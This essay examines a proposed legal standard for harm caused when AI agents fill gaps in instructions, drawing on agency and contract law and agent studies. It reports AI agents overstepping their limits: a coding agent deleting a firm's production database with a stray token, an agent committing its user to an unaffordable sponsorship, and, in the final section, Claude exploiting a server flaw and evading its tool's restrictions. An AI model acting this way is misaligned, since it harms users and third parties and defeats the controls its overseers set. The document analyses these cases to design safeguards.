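# Reasonable defaults as a legal standard for software that fills in missing instructions

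## What happens when an instruction leaves something out?

A *reasonable defaults standard* is a possible legal test for harm that AI agents cause. Under it, responsibility depends on whether the agent filled in a missing part of its instructions reasonably. An AI agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and uses a language model to carry it out through other software, for example by searching the web, sending messages, editing files or paying for things. People rarely describe every detail of a task they give an agent, so the agent fills in the rest. When it does this badly, the loss may fall on the person who gave the instruction, a company that built or supplied the agent, or a stranger at the other end of the transaction.

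*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and book the ticket without further input from the user. The user has asked for the lowest price but has not said whether a six-hour layover is worth saving twenty dollars, whether the price should include a suitcase, or whether the ticket has to be refundable. Each of these is an *instruction gap*, a choice that the task requires but the instruction does not settle. A *completion* is the choice the agent makes to fill a gap in a particular case.

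More careful instructions would close only some of the gaps. *ACCORD* (2026), a paper on language agents, points out that people rely on shared background when they talk and rarely spell out the details that somebody would need in order to act. They also can't foresee what the agent will run into. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. An instruction to buy groceries at the best price doesn't settle whether to buy eggs or go without when bird flu has pushed up their price. Adding more detail can also make performance worse. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that as they added requirements to language models' instructions, the models' performance on those requirements could drop by 19%.

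Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem in people. Agency law covers one person, the agent, who acts on behalf of another, the principal. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't say which courier to use. The assistant has *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the task to need. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may owe the principal the other $50. A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so when software overspends, one of the people or companies involved has to pay that $50.

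Some gaps are easier to notice than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context (which files or sources to use), or the constraints on what the agent may do. They tested five models, each with four versions of the software that manages a model's tools, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents paused to request information. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate hardly changed, but the share of runs that stayed within the constraints fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues counted a breach even when nobody had told the agent about the rule, so the figure measures how far the agents' completions strayed from what the task's author had in mind, not disobedience. Gaps in the constraints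 are awkward for the law because the work comes back finished, and the user may see no sign that there was a choice to make.

### Four responses to a gap

Suppose a user types "free up space on my laptop". The agent can respond to what the request leaves out in four ways.

The agent can apply a fixed setting, which works the same way every time. For example, a programmer may have written a rule that the agent never touches the pictures folder, or that anything it deletes stays in the bin for thirty days.

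The software can infer what a particular user wants from evidence such as duplicate files, installers that nobody has opened for years, or an earlier message about where the backups are. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, notes that agents can sometimes recover the missing information by exploring, for instance by listing a folder's contents.

The software can also act out of habit, doing whatever its training has made likely after a similar request. According to *ACCORD*, agents often make up the details of a command when they could have checked them, relying on assumptions that probably come from training on similar instructions. Habit is hard to distinguish from inference afterwards because a lucky guess and a well-founded one leave the same files on the disk.

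The agent can also stop and ask. Questions take up the user's time, so *LHAW* proposes that agents ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. A *confirmation step* is a narrower version in which the agent works alone up to a certain point, then must describe its plan and get the user's approval. Developers can place that point just before an irreversible action.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes agents that ask about a gap in their instructions, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing the gap. An assumption stated at the top of a research report does little harm, because the reader can reject it and ask for another report. But if an agent states its assumption only after emptying the recycle bin, the user learns of it too late to object.

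### Three cases

In March 2026 the New York Times reported on Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, in an article that also appeared as The Star's *AI agents* (2026). One evening in January he asked an agent called Tasklet to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it texted people connected to the event and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least some meetings over coffee. It succeeded after a long exchange with a Swiss businessman, but it had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

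It is debatable whether Heyneman's instructions left a gap. The newspaper describes the deal as contrary to his original instructions but does not quote them. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built Tasklet, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. Yao reads the case as one about scope, in which Heyneman authorised the agent to get him into Davos and it chose to do so through a large payment without asking him. On that reading, the instruction did not specify what he was willing to spend. If he had told the agent to spend nothing, it simply disobeyed him, and a test of reasonable gap-filling has little to add.

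**The PocketOS deletion.** PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, set out the sequence the next day. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It then found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to tell PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume. Deleting the volume, which held both the live data and its backups, took nine seconds.

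The next morning was a Saturday, and people turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories and emails. He also contacted a lawyer. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive says the company restored the data from another set of backups, kept elsewhere, about half an hour after contacting Crane.

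Much of the coverage dwelt on what the agent wrote when Crane demanded an explanation. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) quotes it as writing, "You never asked me to delete anything." A model's account of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because it is just more generated text. The more interesting part is the safety rule the agent quoted, which prohibited destructive *git* commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and an order to a hosting company is not a git command. Crane counts the rule as broken, and most people would see that its purpose covered this case, but its wording did not, so the safety instruction also left something out. The agent also cited an instruction never to guess, which is so broad that it settles very little.

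In an invented case, a private user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent finds that the largest folder holds family photographs, deletes it, empties the bin, and reports how many gigabytes it has recovered. There are no other copies. Real agents have come close to this. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked one to organise her email, and according to The Star's reprint, the agent started deleting messages by the thousand.

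The losses differ in kind. Heyneman lost only money. PocketOS lost the use of its business data for a weekend, and rental firms that had never dealt with the agent suffered much of the damage. The laptop's owner lost something that no shop could replace and that has almost no market price.

### Settings and generated completions

A *default* is what software does when nobody has told it otherwise. It may be a fixed setting or the product of a trained model, and the PocketOS case involved both. The deletion was a completion, generated on the spot, but existing settings determined how much damage it could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended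 the delay to the programming interface. The token's broad access was another such setting. Crane had made the token for managing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab lists three narrower kinds of access but concedes that the easiest option gave customers more access than they needed.

Customers, regulators and judges can read settings like these before anything goes wrong and compare them with what other companies offer. But nobody could have looked up what Cursor's agent would do about a credential mismatch. New York City had a similar experience with MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that wrongly told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) observes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give that answer.

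Developers can still sample a model's behaviour by giving it the same incomplete instruction many times and counting what it does. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left some of them out of each instruction. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better with formatting requirements (70.7%) than with requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. The guesses also changed between versions of a model. After a minor update in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim when the instruction didn't mention it. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are dated, but developers still have to retest an agent's completions after each update. Rare circumstances,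 where a bad guess may do the most harm, are the hardest to sample.

Written instructions to the model, like the rule about git, fall in between. Anyone with access can read them in advance, but they do not bind the software as a setting does. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advisory and that real limits have to be built into the systems the agent acts on.

### The parties and the law

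The *developer* builds the model or the agent. The *deployer* offers an agent to others or runs one in its own operations, the *user* gives the instruction, and a *third party* is anyone else the agent's act affects. One company can have several of these roles. Shortwave both developed and deployed Tasklet, Heyneman was its user, and the Davos organisers were third parties. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model, and the company behind Cursor developed the agent and offered it to customers. PocketOS was both the user and a deployer, because it ran the agent on its own systems. The rental firms and Railway were third parties, though Railway's settings contributed to the damage.

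Yao complains that public debate tends to blame just one party, either the user, because the agent is only a tool, or the company that built it, because the agent is a product. The law can divide a loss, and four bodies of law matter most here.

Under contract law, a court deciding whether a deal that software made binds someone must begin with *attribution*, which means treating an automated act as the act of a particular person. Whether Heyneman ever owed the 24,000 francs depends on attribution.

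Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Courts judge carelessness against the *standard of care*, the level of caution the law requires in the circumstances. Under *comparative fault*, a court reduces the compensation of claimants who were partly to blame, and Crane might face that argument over the token he left in a file.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The laptop's owner would probably allege a *design defect*, which is a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in one unit or a missing warning. Negligence and product liability both often exclude *pure economic loss*, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and Heyneman's €4,000 looks like that kind of loss.

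Consumer protection law restrains businesses that mislead people or take unfair advantage of them, and some of its rules cover the default settings a company chooses.

No legislature or court appears to have adopted "reasonable defaults" under that name. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers is a scholar's proposal. Yao thinks California's recent AI legislation stops defendants from blaming the machine's autonomy but doesn't settle how users and developers should share a loss. For now, Heyneman, Crane and the owner of the laptop would have to rely on the four existing bodies of law. The question is how often those rules already make the outcome depend on whether the agent's default was reasonable.

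## What would make a default reasonable?

When a user hasn't said what they wanted, a court needs some other standard for judging whether a default is reasonable. Contract lawyers have developed more than one for disputes over matters a contract doesn't mention. Agency law and scholarship on software settings supply others. These standards conflict often enough that calling a default "reasonable" means little without specifying which one applies.

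### Gaps in contracts

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible circumstance. No real contract does this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The parties may not have thought of hurricanes, or may have decided they were too unlikely to be worth including. They may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a court to fill it sensibly. Sometimes one side keeps quiet about a risk that only it knows of, because mentioning it would weaken its bargaining position.

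Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals programmers give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract with a language model would need a score for every possible answer to every possible input, and nobody can write that down. So a gap in an instruction doesn't by itself show that the user was careless.

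When a contract has a gap, a court can fill it with a default rule, a term that applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) distinguishes two ways of choosing the rule. A *majoritarian default* copies what most parties in that position would have agreed to, which saves most people from having to write it down. A *penalty default* is a term that at least one side would dislike, chosen to give that side a reason to speak up.

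Under American sales law, courts will usually fill in a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but they usually refuse to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. A judge can look up the market price of peas, but only the parties know how many they wanted, and they can write the number down far more easily than a court can reconstruct it.

Ayres and Gertner found another penalty default in *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was slow to deliver a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one, so the mill stayed idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, which an ordinary carrier would not have expected. Under that rule, a miller has a reason to tell the carrier that the mill cannot run without the shaft, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

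Contract scholars write about terms that judges read into an agreement, whereas a company builds a software default into its product. A penalty default for AI agents could take either form, and each would push a different party to disclose information. An agent that refuses to book anything without a budget makes the user state one. If the law instead makes the deployer pay for any expensive choice its agent made without mentioning it, the deployer has a reason to reveal how the agent chooses.

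### Reading an instruction

Agency law starts from the principal's instruction. The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's online textbook *Agency*, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

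The section also sets an order for deciding whether the agent's understanding was reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by something, that meaning applies. Otherwise the court considers how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty to the principal. In the textbook's example, somebody hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not a games console. The court judges the agent's reading as of the moment the agent decides how to act, so a sensible reading doesn't become unreasonable because things later went wrong.

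Small print makes this harder. In one of the textbook's exercises, a photographer's business manager pays in a cheque from a magazine. Under the terms printed on the back, endorsing the cheque releases all claims against the magazine. The manager believes she has authority only to bank cheques, so on the wording of section 2.02 she has no authority to give up the photographer's claims.

In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), by contrast, a federal appeals court held homeowners to contract terms printed on the outside of shingle packages that their roofers had opened. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the court drew on the Restatement's comment about incidental acts. An AI agent that ticks "I accept the conditions" while buying a plane ticket resembles the roofers, because nobody can buy the ticket without ticking the box. The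 24,000-franc sponsorship involving Heyneman's agent would be harder to justify as incidental to arranging a talk.

Section 2.02 also refers to the agent's *fiduciary duty*, the duty to act loyally in the principal's interest. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes this duty as a "sticky" default. The law imposes it on every agent without tailoring it to the parties, and the agent can escape it only if the principal, knowing the material facts, consents to a specific act or type of act, not just to the relationship in general. DeMott, who was the Restatement's principal drafter, adds that an agent has to follow what the principal would want at the time of acting, which may differ from what the principal wanted earlier.

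Loyalty matters because a choice can follow all of the user's instructions and still serve someone else's interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because that seller has a deal with the company that runs the agent. The user pays $25 more without being told about the lower price.

Priceline, a travel website, let customers bid for hotel rooms. According to DeMott, it accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and kept the difference without telling the customer. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, customers sued, arguing that the company was their agent and had been disloyal. They lost because the court found that it wasn't their agent. A company offering an AI shopping assistant might use the same defence, so a reasonable defaults standard can't rely on agency law to require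 loyalty. It would have to treat as unreasonable any default chosen for the deployer's benefit, at the user's expense and without the user's knowledge.

### Settings that users can change

In *Setting Software Defaults*, Kesan and Shah (2006) applied the contract scholarship on defaults to software. They argued that defaults should generally match what users would have wanted, except where users don't understand a setting well enough to change it or where the setting affects other people. For cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, they proposed a penalty default: browsers would reject the files, and websites would have to explain why they wanted them. Willis (2014) doubts that such defaults leave consumers well educated.

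One argument for defaulting to the majority's preference is that everyone else can opt out. A browser's owner can change the cookie setting, and somebody who leaves it alone has arguably accepted it. This argument is much weaker when an agent fills in a missing instruction, because users can't change a choice they have never seen. If the agent doesn't reveal its choice before acting, the minority is stuck with the majority's preference, and the deployer can't cite their silence as consent.

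### Four tests on one flight

These sources suggest four possible tests of a reasonable default:

- It is what most users would want. This is the majoritarian rule, and also where Kesan and Shah begin.
- It is what this user would want, as far as the agent can reasonably tell. This follows section 2.02.
- It does the least irreversible harm. This has less of a legal pedigree than the others. A close relative is the idea of penalising a robot for its impact on its surroundings, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from work by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016.
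- It forces the missing information into the open before the agent does anything costly. This is the penalty default.

Suppose a user types "book me a flight to the conference" and the agent finds three tickets. The cheapest costs $310, is nonrefundable and has a six-hour layover. A nonrefundable ticket for a direct flight costs $390, and a refundable ticket for the same flight costs $520. Suppose also that sales records show most people on this route would pay about $20 to avoid each hour of waiting and another $20 for the right to a refund. This user has flown to five conferences in the past year and bought the cheapest ticket every time.

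| Test | Fares as above | Refundable ticket drops to $400 | Layover shrinks to one hour | Every ticket can be cancelled free for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | $390 direct | $400 refundable | $310 cheapest | $390 direct |
| This user | $310 cheapest | $310 cheapest | $310 cheapest | $310 cheapest |
| Least irreversible harm | $520 refundable | $400 refundable | $520 refundable | Any of them, if the user hears in time |
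| Forcing information | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first | Book one, then ask the same day |

With the original fares, each test leads to a different ticket. Most travellers would pay $80 more to avoid a wait that they value avoiding at $120, but they wouldn't pay $130 for a right to a refund that they value at $20. If the refundable ticket drops to $400, it costs only $10 more than the other direct ticket, so the majority's choice is also the cautious one. If the layover shrinks to an hour, most travellers would take the cheapest ticket, as this user would. Free cancellation helps most, because a wrong guess then costs little as long as the agent reports what it has done.

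Finding the majority's answer requires putting a price on waiting, which is harder to observe than a fare. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a warning about this from the economics of pay. A garage that paid its mechanics for each completed repair, which is easy to count, gave them a reason to mislead customers about what needed repairing. Likewise, a tester who compared travel-booking software on fares alone would favour software that leaves people waiting in airports. A majoritarian test also ignores the size of the losses. If nine users in ten save $10 each and the tenth loses $390, the default is a bad one even though it suits most people, because users lose more in total than they save.

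The evidence about this user is stronger, but five cheap tickets don't prove much. The user may have paid for those trips personally, while an employer is paying for this one. Under section 2.02, a human assistant would be expected to take that change into account if they knew about it, but not if they had no way of knowing.

Choosing the ticket that is easiest to undo will usually waste money. If *p* is the chance that the trip falls through, the refundable ticket costs 520 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, while the cheapest costs $310 whether or not the trip happens. The refundable ticket therefore saves money only if *p* is above about 40%, and few people book a flight when they are that unsure of going.

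Asking the user avoids guesswork but takes the user's time, and it may also reveal information that the deployer can use against them. A user who tells the agent that they would pay up to $500 has also told the deployer. When Priceline's customers bid more for a hotel room than Priceline paid for it, the company kept the difference. Information-forcing works best when the party that receives the information has to use it loyally.

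The tests differ much less on the worst outcomes. Most people would not want software to delete the only copies of their family photographs, and there was no sign that the laptop's owner was an exception. The deletion was irreversible, and a short question would have prevented it. The result is the same for PocketOS's database. The choice of test matters most for completions like the layover, where sensible people differ, but most of those disputes are too small to reach a court.

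A court could also apply the tests in sequence. Section 2.02 already orders two of them, putting what the agent knows about the principal ahead of what a reasonable person would assume. A further rule could require the agent to ask first when an act is hard to undo and there is little evidence about the user. The agent could then pick a seat on its own but would have to ask before emptying the bin.

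### Third parties, private data and inaction

Suppose the agent books refundable seats on three flights and cancels two the night before. The user keeps every option open and loses nothing, so the booking does well on the tests that consider only the user. But other travellers find the flights full. Riedl and Desai describe bots that already do something like this to restaurants, booking tables to resell them and sometimes leaving them empty.

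Kesan and Shah treat harm to others as an exception to what users would have wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further and make other people part of what the instruction means. In their example, a worker hired to carry boxes across a room finds a vase in the way. The contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase. The worker knows that courts and customs add *implied terms* to the contract, and that breaking the vase could lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system should learn to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, and that this is different from learning what one person prefers.

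I think this is closer to how people read instructions than a list of exceptions would be.

It leaves open which community's norms count, and people disagree about whether holding spare seats is rude or prudent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer it as a conjecture and leave the technical tools for others to build. Riedl and Desai make the more modest proposal that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for, so that a restaurant can turn away a reseller and still serve a regular customer. Disclosure protects people who deal with the agent directly, but it would not have helped the car rental firms in the PocketOS case, which didn't know the agent existed.

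Defaults that suit a particular user require information about that user. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* reports that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for his work on nudges, sees promise in personalised defaults but concedes that they would require an enormous amount of data, some of it private. He proposes having no default for the privacy setting itself, so that people must choose how much to share. This addresses consent, but users who share nothing will get cruder guesses. Section 2.02 suggests a fair way to judge those guesses, because it refers to circumstances of which the agent has notice. An agent would be excused for missing a clash in the user's calendar if it had no access to the calendar, but not if it had read it.

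A cautious default can also do harm by leaving things undone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this point against the rule that a robot should minimise its impact, using the example of a robot that carries boxes through a room with a vase in its path. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, and a rule that always favours the smallest change to the room gives the wrong result. But those same patients may hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely, in which case a rule that always favours speed is wrong too.

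The best reply is that inaction is also a choice with consequences. A missed conference is as irreversible as a wasted fare. But once a court counts both, it can't identify the safe default by asking which option changes the least. It has to compare how likely and how serious each outcome was, much as negligence law weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk. If the user types the request at midnight and goes to bed, an agent that waits for an answer may lose the last seat overnight. If it buys the $520 ticket and leaves a message instead, it has spent more than the user would have liked, but the user can still cancel in the morning.

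## How do today's agents fill gaps, and what else could they do?

The four tests from the flight example all appear, in some form, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document setting out how the company wants its models to behave. Models should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, which is the majoritarian test. They should also consider the context and the user's history. If an agent can't tell what the user wants, it should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. If an instruction looks like a mistake, it should ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

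OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules for agents to September 2025 and mention no change to them since, although the company last revised the document in August 2026. The central rule is that an agent and its user should agree on a *scope of autonomy*: what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it has to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant replies with a short list and asks whether it may go ahead. The list includes three things the user hadn't mentioned: non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The assistant proposes how to fill the gaps before it spends any money, and the user can correct everything in one reply. A similar message to Heyneman at bedtime would have given him a chance to set a budget.

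OpenAI suggests recording the agreed limits in fields for the maximum cost, the latest time and the permitted tools, so that other software can enforce them. The agent must stop when its time runs out, and any agents it brings in must work within the same limits. OpenAI also restricts how far a model may go in inferring what a user wants. The model can suggest ways to make up with a colleague after a quarrel, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

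OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task resembles the laptop case. A user says "clean up my desktop," and the assistant deletes all the files. In another example, a user asks for help unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. OpenAI prefers a reply that offers to archive the emails, so that the user can recover them, and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing. Simply starting to delete the emails counts as a violation, even though the user asked for deletion.

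These rules are a target for how models should behave, usually up to three months ahead, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which acknowledges that the models the company sells do not fully comply. Training can lag behind the text, and no training process covers every unusual situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The rules are therefore better evidence of the risks OpenAI knew about than of what its models do.

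### How often agents ask

Researchers test how agents handle missing details by removing some from complete instructions and seeing whether the agent asks for them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. It used GPT-4o to shorten each report, mainly by cutting error messages and code snippets, and gave the short versions to six models working as coding agents. GPT-4o also played the user, answering any questions from the full report or replying that it didn't have the information.

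When the researchers made the agents ask questions, all six models fixed significantly more bugs than they did from the short reports alone. The largest improvement was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. Asking added only 10 steps to Claude Sonnet 4's average, which rose from 65 when it worked alone to 75. When it had to guess, the same model explored the code so extensively that the researchers could afford to run it on only 100 of the 500 reports.

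But the agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions prompted them to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a complete report or a shortened one, and varied how strongly they encouraged it to ask questions. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened report and none of the complete ones. In the table, a *missed gap* is a shortened report the agent didn't ask about, and a *needless question* is a complete report it did ask about.

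| Model | Missed gaps, told it may ask | Needless questions, told it may ask | Missed gaps, told asking is critical | Needless questions, told asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

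The stronger wording improved Claude Sonnet 4 on both counts. With the same wording, Llama asked about nearly everything and Deepseek-v2 asked much less than before. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good at fixing bugs as Claude Sonnet 4. A deployer who adds "ask if anything is unclear" to an agent's instructions can't know the effect without testing it on that model.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how careful it is. When required to ask, the two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked roughly four questions each, mostly about things they could not have found there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

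The simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. The shortened reports were also barer than most incomplete reports that people write, so the gaps should have been easier to notice, which makes the misses look worse. Some good guesses may have relied on prior knowledge of the projects, which Qwen 3 Coder sometimes used to fill in missing details. A wrong guess in this study led only to a failed software test, so the results are little evidence of how often a bad completion does damage, though they do show how well agents notice missing information.

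*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) covers more recent models and ordinary office work. Its researchers ran three models through 100 sessions each in a simulated company. Every task was missing details, and the models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Asking that late may mean some rework if the question is about the layout of a report, but it's too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong folder.

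Not every session without a question was a failure. The tasks came from *LHAW*, and an agent may be able to find a missing detail without asking. The Claude Sonnet models, for example, searched the code before they asked. All three models have successors, which may ask more often or at better moments. Still, the three belong to roughly the same generation, and one asked in half its sessions while another never did. A developer whose agent never asks will therefore find it hard to argue that asking was technically impossible.

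### Limiting the damage from a wrong guess

Developers can also let an agent guess and limit the loss if it guesses wrong. Several controls do this, but which ones work depends on the kind of loss.

A confirmation step requires the software to recognise that the next act needs approval, hold it back, describe it in terms the user can check, and then release only that act. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, a Filipino-language version of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which the company introduced in November 2026. It lets an agent make purchases with a saved card. Before each payment, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The agent never receives the real card details.

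A payment suits this approach because a few standard fields describe it fully. Most acts are harder to summarise. If Cursor's agent had asked Crane for permission to delete a storage volume to fix a login problem, he might have said yes without realising that the volume held live data and backups. The agent would have needed to tell him what was on the volume, and it might not have checked.

Users also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. OpenAI warns that an agent that keeps asking permission for trivial things may teach its user to approve everything automatically, but it doesn't estimate the risk. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, one of those requests is for a dangerous act, and the user reads one request in ten. The user then has a 10% chance of catching the dangerous act. If the developer removes 45 harmless requests and the user reads four of the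 remaining five, the chance rises to 80%. This works only if the developer can tell which requests are harmless, because a dangerous act mistaken for a harmless one would go ahead without the user being asked.

Some users switch off approval prompts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has selected an "auto-apply code" option, which OpenAI treats as permission for the assistant to change the code directly. Before treating every approval as informed consent, a court would need to know how often people click without reading. Developers are well placed to measure this, since the approvals pass through their software.

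A spending cap is a limit that the payment system enforces whatever the model generates. It is easy to set up and understand, but it wouldn't have stopped Heyneman's agent from agreeing to the sponsorship. The agent promised the 24,000 francs in an exchange of messages rather than paying them, and a limit on a card doesn't apply to promises. To stop it, the software would have had to hold back any message that committed Heyneman to something, and promises are much harder to detect than charges.

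One option is to limit the agent's permissions. Under what security engineers call the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. If the token in the PocketOS case had worked only for managing web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete anything. But somebody has to decide in advance what the task requires. With too little access, the agent gets stuck and the user has to step in, while too much access, as in the PocketOS case, goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

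In a **dry run**, the agent works out what it would do and shows the result without doing it. This would have worked well in the laptop case, because a computer can list the folders it is about to delete, with their sizes, with very little work. The owner would have seen the family photographs at the top. A dry run is much less useful for a negotiation, because the agent can't find out how a Swiss businessman will respond to an offer without making it.

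**Reversible actions.** OpenAI tells its models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially those the agent can reverse without the user's help. Railway's 48-hour delay also makes actions easier to reverse, and would have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption if it had covered the programming interface at the time.

The laptop is harder because files in the bin still take up space, so an agent that never empties the bin hasn't done what the user asked. OpenAI also recommends making a backup before an irreversible step, but a laptop that needs space may have no room for one. A careful agent could start by deleting installers and other files the user can download again. If that didn't free enough space, it could ask about the rest.

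**Activity logs.** A log records what the agent did and in what order. It can help someone repair the damage and work out who was responsible, but it doesn't prevent damage by itself. Yao treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. A log can also help to distinguish inference from habit. A deletion looks like a reasoned mistake if the log shows that the agent first opened the photo folder and compared it with a complete backup, but like a blind guess if the agent never opened the folder. Logging also creates a privacy risk, since a full record of what an agent read in someone's email is nearly as sensitive as the email.

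Most of these controls have long been common in ordinary software. In the laptop and PocketOS cases, at least one of them would have taken little effort and would probably have prevented the loss. Heyneman's case is harder. The most promising remedy is the one OpenAI proposes for the London trip, a short exchange about money before the agent starts.

### When agents get around the limits

Controls only help if agents don't get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real computer systems that it should not have. It submitted a sensitive form on a website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, found ways to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged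 to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

In many of these cases, a restriction had already settled what the agent was allowed to do, so they are not strictly instruction gaps. But restrictions can be incomplete too, like the safety rule in the PocketOS case, which covered only git commands. A limit on a web tool blocks one route to a page but may leave open whether the agent can look for another. People usually understand that such a limit applies to the other routes too. Anthropic's examples suggest that developers can't rely on a model to infer this, and that a restriction has to rule out the other routes itself.

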